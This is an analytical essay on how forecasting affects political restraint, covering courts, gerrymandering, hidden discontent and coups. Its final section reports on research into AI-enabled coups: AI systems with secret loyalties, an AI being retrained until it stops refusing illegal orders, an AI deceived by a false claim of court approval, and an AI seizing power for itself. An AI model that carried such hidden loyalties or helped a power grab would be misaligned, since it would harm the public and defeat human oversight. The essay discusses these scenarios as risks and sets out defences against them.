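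Stephenson's *When the Devil Turns …* (2003) models independent courts as a way for competing parties to enforce mutual restraint. In the model, support for the courts lasts only if politics is competitive enough, judicial doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties are sufficiently risk-averse and forward-looking. In the example, if parties valued the next period only half as much as this one, an incumbent would hold back only if its chance of governing were at most 50 per cent, so restraint could last only between exactly equal parties. Rulings must be moderate because a party that the judges always rule against would accept limits while in office and get no protection while out of it.

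### Rules written before anyone knows whom they will favour

Before the forecast, both parties in the example would agree to a constitution that effectively banned abuse, because each expects to lose 1 per period if abuse is possible. Once they learn that one of them has a 95 per cent chance of governing, that party expects to gain 0.8 per period from abuse and has no reason to sign.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the general argument in 1962 that people choosing long-lasting rules cannot easily tell whom the rules will favour, so they have reason to choose ones they could live with in any position. The philosopher John Rawls later asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Better forecasts would not affect this thought experiment, which he called the "veil of ignorance", but they could remove the real uncertainty that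 Buchanan and Tullock described.

Virginia's legislature is an unusually clear example. In 2019, when Republicans held narrow majorities and an election was approaching, legislators voted by large margins for a constitutional amendment to let a commission draw electoral districts. The amendment had to pass again after the election, in which Democrats won both chambers. In 2020 only nine of the 55 Democrats in the lower house voted for it, and it passed because all the Republicans did. Voters approved it that November.

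A party that already knows it is stronger might still agree to fair rules in return for something else. In the example, a ban on abuse raises the weaker party's payoff by 2.8 per period and lowers the stronger party's by only 0.8, so both could gain from a deal. But the stronger party might take what it was offered and then break its promise.

### Argentina's delayed reform

Something like this happened in Argentina in the 1990s. Carlos Menem, a Peronist, became president in 1989 and had Congress add four seats to the Supreme Court, which had often ruled against his predecessor. Two judges resigned in protest, so Menem chose six of the nine. But the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and he needed two-thirds of each chamber of Congress to start changing it.

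According to Finkel's *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s* (2004), the opposition Radicals agreed to let President Carlos Menem run again in exchange for checks on his power. Three judges would leave the Supreme Court, and their replacements would give the Radicals a five-to-four majority. The 1994 constitution also created an independent council to choose candidates for the lower federal courts.

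The two parties wrote these rules with some idea of whom they would favour. The Radicals wanted a third senator for each province, reserved for the leading opposition candidate, because they expected to gain eight seats from it. They also wanted voters to elect the mayor of Buenos Aires, a post they expected to win.

Menem got what he wanted from the bargain once the constitution let him run, but the limits on him depended on later steps that he could delay. The third judge did not resign until after Menem's re-election in 1995. Menem gave the seat to Adolfo Vázquez, who explained his selection by saying, "Because I am a friend of Menem's." The council was due to start work by August 1995, but the law needed to set it up stalled in Congress. The International Monetary Fund complained about the delay but did not penalise Argentina.

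In October 1997 the Peronists lost the midterm elections, winning 36 per cent of the vote against 46 per cent for an alliance that included the Radicals. Argentines treated such results as forecasts, because the Radicals had suffered a similar defeat in 1987 and then lost the presidency in 1989. Finkel argues that the Peronists implemented the judicial reforms only once they expected to lose power, and did so as insurance.

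The timing fits her argument, but Menem already had another kind of insurance, because the judges he had chosen could protect him and his policies after he left office. Such judges may not stay loyal, though. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke found that rulings against weak Argentine governments clustered near the end of their time in power, and argued that judges were distancing themselves from rulers who were about to leave office. If everyone could foresee a change of government, loyal judges might desert a president earlier, giving him more reason to want independent ones.

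### Tests across many countries

Many studies of political insurance measured only how likely a government was to lose office. Brad Epperly, another political scientist, pointed out that what happens to leaders afterwards also matters, because independent courts can protect them from politically motivated prosecution. In the game, if the loss from being out of office under an abusive government were 9 instead of 3, perhaps because former leaders went to prison, restraint would be worthwhile for a party with up to an 89 per cent chance of governing, instead of 72 per cent.

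Data from 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006 support this broader version of the theory. The measure of risk multiplies the strength of the opposition in the legislature by one plus the share of earlier post-war leaders who were jailed, exiled or killed after leaving office. Within a country, courts tended to be more independent when this risk was higher, even after accounting for national income and the age of the democracy.

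Showing that the risk caused the independence is harder, because independent courts may themselves prevent the punishment of former leaders. One way around this is to predict the risk from oil production, foreign aid and the treatment of former leaders in neighbouring countries. On that estimate, moving from a fairly low risk to a fairly high one raises judicial independence by one standard deviation, a large effect. But the method assumes that oil and aid affect courts only through this risk, which is doubtful, and a statistical check on the assumption nearly failed.

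Autocrats have more to fear from losing power than democratic leaders do, and they usually lose it without an election. Davis (2024), in *The “Case” for Independent Courts*, estimated their risk of losing it in each year from 1960 to 2010 from the ruler's age, civil unrest and economic crisis. Courts were more independent where the estimated risk was higher, but the relationship was weak. Across 2,212 yearly observations, a one-unit increase in the risk measure went with an increase of 0.015 on a 0-to-1 scale of independence. The three factors also explained very little about which regimes fell. Davis replies that they were meant to capture what a ruler would notice, not to predict which regimes would fall. No one observed what these rulers, or the democratic leaders in the larger data set, expected.

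### Governments that lean on judges to avoid losing

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013) compared 97 democracies between 2000 and 2008, measuring judicial independence by experts' ratings and electoral competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs. Closer competition went with more independent courts in advanced democracies but less independent courts in developing ones. The comparison uses averages for the whole period, so it cannot show whether a country's courts changed as its elections became closer.

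One of its examples is Ecuador, where opposition legislators tried to impeach President Lucio Gutiérrez in 2004 over alleged corruption. He and his allies in Congress responded by replacing 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges. Congress removed him from office the following year, after public protests.

Popova (2012), in *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies*, tested the insurance theory on about 1,000 lower-court decisions in Russia and Ukraine between 1998 and 2004. Ukraine's government faced much stronger competition than Russia's, so under the theory it should have interfered less with judges. Popova found that it interfered more. In disputes over whether a candidate could stay on the ballot, she estimated that serious candidates backed by Ukraine's government were 27 percentage points more likely to win than serious opposition candidates. The gap in Russia was about 12 points and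 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

*Judges and Politicians* explains why a weak government might behave this way. Only a government that might lose the next election needs a judge to remove a rival from the ballot. In a new democracy, a party may consist of little more than its leader and a few rich backers, so one ruling can destroy it. Politicians there also have less reason to give up an advantage now for protection later, because they do not know whether the rules, or their own parties, will last that long. Popova limits her theory to countries that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies. The theory also rests on only two countries, and Russia's government had other ways to weaken opponents, such as rewriting the law on party registration.

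The repeated game treats the incumbent's chance of governing as fixed, so it leaves out the motive to abuse power in order to stay in office. Suppose abuse also raises that chance from 50 to 75 per cent. The incumbent then gains 1 from abuse instead of losing 8, so it no longer holds back, even though the parties started out equal. A government that expects to lose may therefore strengthen the courts if it thinks the result is settled, or pressure them if it thinks it can still change the result.

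### Drawing electoral maps

In many American states, the legislature can legally change election results by redrawing the districts. When legislators predict how people will vote and draw the lines accordingly, they weaken elections as a check on themselves. This is called gerrymandering. The usual method is to pack the other party's supporters into a few districts and spread the rest too thinly to win anywhere else.

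Suppose a state has ten districts of 100 voters each, and each party has 500 supporters. The party drawing the map puts ten of its supporters in each of two districts and 60 in each of the other eight. It then wins eight of the ten seats with half the vote. It could aim for nine by putting five supporters in one district and 55 in each of the rest. But if six of its supporters in each of those nine districts switched sides, it would lose all nine, whereas with the first map it would still win its eight seats after the same switch. A party can therefore risk thinner margins when it can forecast the vote more accurately.

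Mapmakers base their forecasts mainly on past election results for small areas, which they can combine with census data and voter registration records. Software lets them compare many possible maps. Party loyalty makes the forecasts fairly reliable. In 2024, all but 16 of the 435 US House districts chose the same party for Congress as for president. Mapmakers have a much harder time foreseeing how the whole country will shift over the ten years that a map usually lasts.

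The Republican aides who drew Wisconsin's State Assembly map in 2011 calculated that 59 of the 99 seats would lean Republican. The party won 60 the next year with slightly less than half the vote. In Pennsylvania, Republicans won 12 of the state's 19 US House seats in 2002 under a map they had drawn, but in 2008 Democrats won 12 of the 19.

In 2023, Christopher Kenny, Cory McCartan and their colleagues measured the national effect of gerrymandering by comparing the House maps drawn after the 2020 census with many computer-generated alternatives. They found that it was widespread but that the two parties' efforts mostly cancelled out, leaving Republicans with about two extra seats on average. Gerrymandering also reduced the number of competitive seats and made the House less responsive to changes in the national vote. Voters may therefore find it harder to remove their representatives even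 when neither party gains much over the other.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that federal judges cannot decide complaints about electoral maps drawn for party advantage. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, warned that better data and software were making gerrymanders more effective and longer-lasting. State courts and independent commissions can still restrain mapmakers in some states.

States normally redraw their districts once a decade, but in 2025 President Trump urged Republicans in Texas to do it early. The president's party usually loses House seats in midterm elections, and Republicans had only a narrow majority to defend. California's governor threatened to redraw his state's map in response, but in August Texas still adopted a map intended to win Republicans five more seats. The threat may have failed because Republicans expected to gain more across the country than they would lose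 in California. In November California's voters replaced their independent commission's map with one intended to give Democrats five more seats.

Republicans in Missouri and North Carolina also adopted new maps, each meant to win the party one more seat, while Indiana's Republican-controlled Senate rejected one in December. The Supreme Court allowed Texas to use its map for the 2026 elections. In January 2026 Virginia's legislature, again under Democratic control, approved an amendment that would let it bypass the commission created in 2020 if voters ratified the change.

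California's new map is due to lapse after the 2030 census, when the commission takes over again. This leaves the parties some chance of returning to restraint, whereas in the repeated game one abuse ends it for good. The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 will test the forecasts behind the Texas and California maps. Several of the new Texas districts depend on Hispanic voters supporting Republicans about as strongly as they did in 2024. If those voters swing back, the party could win fewer than the five extra seats it planned for.

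## Refusal by soldiers, officials and citizens

A government that has escaped the courts and no longer fears elections still needs people to carry out its orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building, but that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

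If Yoon did give the order, he presumably expected the commander to obey. A president who had known the commander would refuse would have put someone else in charge first. Rulers have to be careful about what they order partly because they can't tell who would refuse.

### Hidden preferences

A ruler can ask people whether they are loyal, but he learns less as honest answers become more dangerous. Suppose 30 of 100 officers would refuse to fire on a crowd. If officers who admit this lose a promotion, perhaps 20 of the 30 will admit it. If they are executed, all 100 will swear to obey. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma.

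In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) based a theory of revolution on the gap between what people want and what they say they want. In his model, people weigh the rewards of siding openly with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of lying about their views. Each side can offer greater rewards as its support grows.

In a simplified version, let *x* be how much a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and *S* the share of people she expects to support it openly. Siding with the opposition is worth *S* + *x* to her, and siding with the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). She joins the opposition when *S* exceeds 1 − *x*. Someone whose *x* is 0.8 waits until she expects more than 20 per cent of people to support the opposition openly. If the government adds a reward of 0.4 for loyalty, she waits until she expects more than 40 per cent, even though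 her private preference hasn't changed.

Such a government can look secure until shortly before it falls. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In June 1978, the Shah still thought the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that spring that the Shah would survive it. Kuran found that the French Revolution of 1789 and the Russian one of February 1917 were similarly unexpected. In an interview with Persuasion, he said that such events would be easy to foresee if people's preferences were "written on their foreheads".

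Knowing what subjects privately think might not be enough to predict a revolution. In Kuran's model, private discontent can't start a revolution by itself, because people also have to believe that others will join them. A ruler would also need to know what his subjects expect of one another and how they would react to his moves. The Shah gave the press more freedom, apparently to forestall American pressure over human rights, and Kuran thinks this helped the opposition grow.

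### One person in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square who might riot. The same arithmetic applies to a protest. Suppose one person will protest alone, another will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who will join once the other 99 have. The first person's protest then leads all 100 to protest.

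If the person who was waiting for one other instead waits for two, the first person still starts, but nobody is willing to be second, so the protest ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

A ruler who knows everyone's threshold can stop the original protest by winning over or arresting one person, such as the one who would start it. If he knows only the average threshold, he can't tell whom to approach or even whether a protest is likely. Arresting one person at random stops the protest only when it reaches that person's threshold, so about 50 people take part on average.

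This crowd is unusually easy to disrupt, though. Even ten random arrests would reduce the protest to about eight people on average. Suppose instead that the crowd contains two people with each threshold from 0 to 49. The ruler can still easily stop the protest by arresting the two people who would protest alone, if he knows who they are. Ten random arrests would have only about a 1 per cent chance of stopping it, and otherwise the remaining 90 people would all join.

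People also don't follow their thresholds exactly. In the crowd where the protest stopped at one, two people are waiting for two others. If each has a 10 per cent chance every hour of joining early, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will join within five hours, and then everyone else follows. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so more predictable. A ruler might then find it easier to forecast the size of the crowd but harder to stop the protest by removing one person.

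### Agreeing on what to resist

Citizens also need to know whether others will resist with them. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that a ruler can abuse one group as long as another continues to support him. To stop him, citizens have to agree on which acts they will all resist, and a constitution can help by defining those acts clearly.

Suppose a ruler can survive resistance from either of two groups but not from both. One group will resist if he closes more than three newspapers, and the other if he closes more than five. He can safely close five if he knows this, but may stop at one or two if he doesn't. A constitution that forbids closing any newspaper gives both groups the same threshold for resisting, and each has reason to expect the other to act on it. Predicting the groups' behaviour then helps the ruler little, unless he learns that one of them would not really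 resist. He may also try to close only newspapers that one group reads, much as a strong state deals with its neighbours one at a time.

A ruler's knowledge of discontent is most useful to him while citizens don't share it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2017), not the forecaster Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, describes how rebels may use violence to inform the public. If people believe that guerrillas need local support to mount many attacks, a wave of attacks may convince them that their neighbours oppose the government too. A leaked government forecast showing widespread discontent might have the same effect without violence.

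### Forecasting uprisings and coups

In 2010 Jack Goldstone and his colleagues presented a model that could distinguish countries heading for political instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80 per cent accuracy. But instability is rare, so even a model that accurate would raise mostly false alarms.

Protests are easier to forecast when their organisers advertise them. EMBERS, an American research system, began issuing forecasts of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries in 2012, using tweets, news and economic data. Its developers reported that it forecast the rise and fall in protests in Brazil in June 2013. Some of this forecasting was closer to detection than prediction, since people were already discussing their plans in public. A forecaster would have less evidence under a government that punishes such talk.

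Theories of hidden discontent can also make a stable government look fragile. *China at the Tipping Point?*, a 2013 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, drew on threshold models and East Germany's collapse to argue that the Chinese regime's resilience was approaching its limits. The Communist Party still governs more than 13 years later. The article also listed reasons why China might differ, including a growing economy and more skilful police. It set no date for its forecast, which makes the forecast hard to judge.

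A ruler who fears a coup needs to know which officers would join it, and a forecast for the whole country does not help with this. An officer's choice also depends on what he thinks other officers will do. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana and elsewhere, argued that soldiers mostly try to end up on the winning side, which is why plotters hurry to seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have won. In Romania in 1989, according to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, the army reluctantly repressed the uprising until it realised that the regime was lost.

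Past loyalty can be a poor guide to whether soldiers will obey. An elite army unit in Madagascar helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009. In October 2025 the same unit urged soldiers not to shoot at protesters, and within days it took power from President Rajoelina.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

There is better evidence about whether technology helps governments control protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police purchases of facial-recognition AI. Police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest. Simply comparing places with a lot of the technology to places with little would therefore be misleading, because police were buying it where they expected trouble.

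When there is unrest elsewhere in China, rain, thunder and other weather conditions affect whether it also breaks out in a particular place. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell, the Tsarina wrote similarly that the strikers in the capital would probably stay at home if it were very cold. Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that usually favours unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

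A one-standard-deviation increase in past police purchases of AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI purchases by banks, hospitals and schools had no detectable effect, which makes it less likely that the result is explained by places with more police AI being richer or better governed.

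The weather is close to random, but the purchases are not, so some other difference between places could explain part of the result. The basic estimate for AI is only borderline statistically significant, though it is somewhat stronger with some added controls. Unrest that depends on the weather may also be easier to discourage than a determined uprising. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

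Police can use facial recognition to identify people at a protest, which is different from predicting who will go. It probably discourages protests mainly because people who expect the police to recognise them will wait for a larger crowd before they join. Fewer protests may leave the government knowing less about its citizens. Some scholars think reports of local unrest help China's central government find out what local officials are hiding, and it loses that information if people stay at home.

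Police departments that had bought more AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. A force with fewer officers on patrol has fewer people who might refuse to break up a crowd.

### Predicting refusal and no longer needing people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him would not need to predict which of them would refuse.

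Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 people. Each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing and exposing the plan, and one exposure is enough to ruin it. A leader could improve his chances in two separate ways, by choosing people who are very unlikely to refuse or by using machines for most of the work.

| How the leader carries out the order | People needed | Chance that each refuses | Chance that nobody refuses |
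|---|---|---|---|
| People chosen without foresight | 100 | 2% | 13% |
| People chosen by good prediction | 100 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Machines do most of the work | 5 | 2% | 90% |
| Machines and good prediction | 5 | 0.1% | 99.5% |

Prediction and automation help the leader equally here, but they require different defences. A state can make prediction harder by assigning soldiers to sensitive posts at random and at short notice, but this does nothing against a leader who no longer needs soldiers. To guard against such a leader, the state has to limit what machines can do without human approval, or make sure that the machines will refuse.

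In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry badly damaged Nixon. If Nixon had foreseen the refusals, he could have filled the first two posts with more obedient people and avoided the resignations.

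Davidson and colleagues think AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might use systems loyal to him to build the next generation with the same hidden loyalty, until such systems were running military robots. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have been very difficult to do unnoticed in 2025, and that all their scenarios need far more capable AI than existed then. They also expect pressure for government and military systems to obey the law.

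They recommend using that pressure to create a new kind of refusal. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and independent groups would test the systems for secret loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to seize power.

But a machine's refusal may be easier to foresee than a soldier's. A general can't be certain whether a soldier would fire on a crowd until he faces one, but the general could test a robot's software on thousands of simulated crowds. If he also controlled its training, he could retrain it until it stopped refusing. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems may be easier to deceive than people because they know less about what is happening around them. A robot that obeys only lawful orders might still storm a parliament if someone told it that a court had approved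 it.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, objects that a person who seizes power this way has to trust the AI. He can't easily use people to control it at the same time, so the AI could take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues also consider this possible and say that such a coup might succeed only until the AI turned on the coup's leader. This danger would deter a leader who took it seriously, but it might not deter one who was sure the AI would obey him.

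For some time, people would also have to keep the machines running. If five engineers could shut down a robot army, the leader would depend on them as Yoon depended on his commanders. But he would have far fewer people to watch and could study each of them much more closely.

### What still limits such a ruler

People behave differently when they know someone is watching. In Iran, most politically significant people rushed to join the Shah's new party in the 1970s, although many privately resented it. A model trained on such behaviour would learn who acts loyal. Its training data would include few real refusals, because most people never receive an order they would refuse. If officials worked out which signs of loyalty the model used, they could fake those too, which would make its forecasts less accurate.

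Mistaken predictions can also create enemies. Suppose 100 of a country's 10,000 officers would join a coup, and a system correctly classifies 95 per cent of them and 95 per cent of the loyal officers. It flags 95 disloyal officers and 495 loyal ones. If the ruler dismisses all 590, and one in five of the wrongful dismissals turns a loyal colleague against him, he removes 95 enemies and gains 99. He might do better to watch the flagged officers quietly or move them away from the capital.

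Moving troops can also go wrong. In early 1917 the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and most of their replacements in the capital were new recruits who sympathized more with the civilians. The replacement units disintegrated when they met the crowds. Even if the Tsar had foreseen this, he would have had to choose between protecting himself and fighting Germany.

The ruler's opponents may have similar forecasting tools. Kuran thinks revolutionary leaders succeed partly because they are unusually good at sensing hidden discontent. An opposition with good forecasts could find the people most willing to act first. It could also publish its estimates. In one of Kuran's illustrations, nobody openly supports the opposition, yet everyone would join it if they came to believe that more than 20 per cent already did. A credible poll could start such a revolution, even if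 the government had the same figures.

The ruler also has to trust whoever runs his forecasting system. A security chief who knows which officers are disloyal knows whom to recruit for a coup, and he can omit himself from the list of suspects he gives the ruler. In October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at a dinner.
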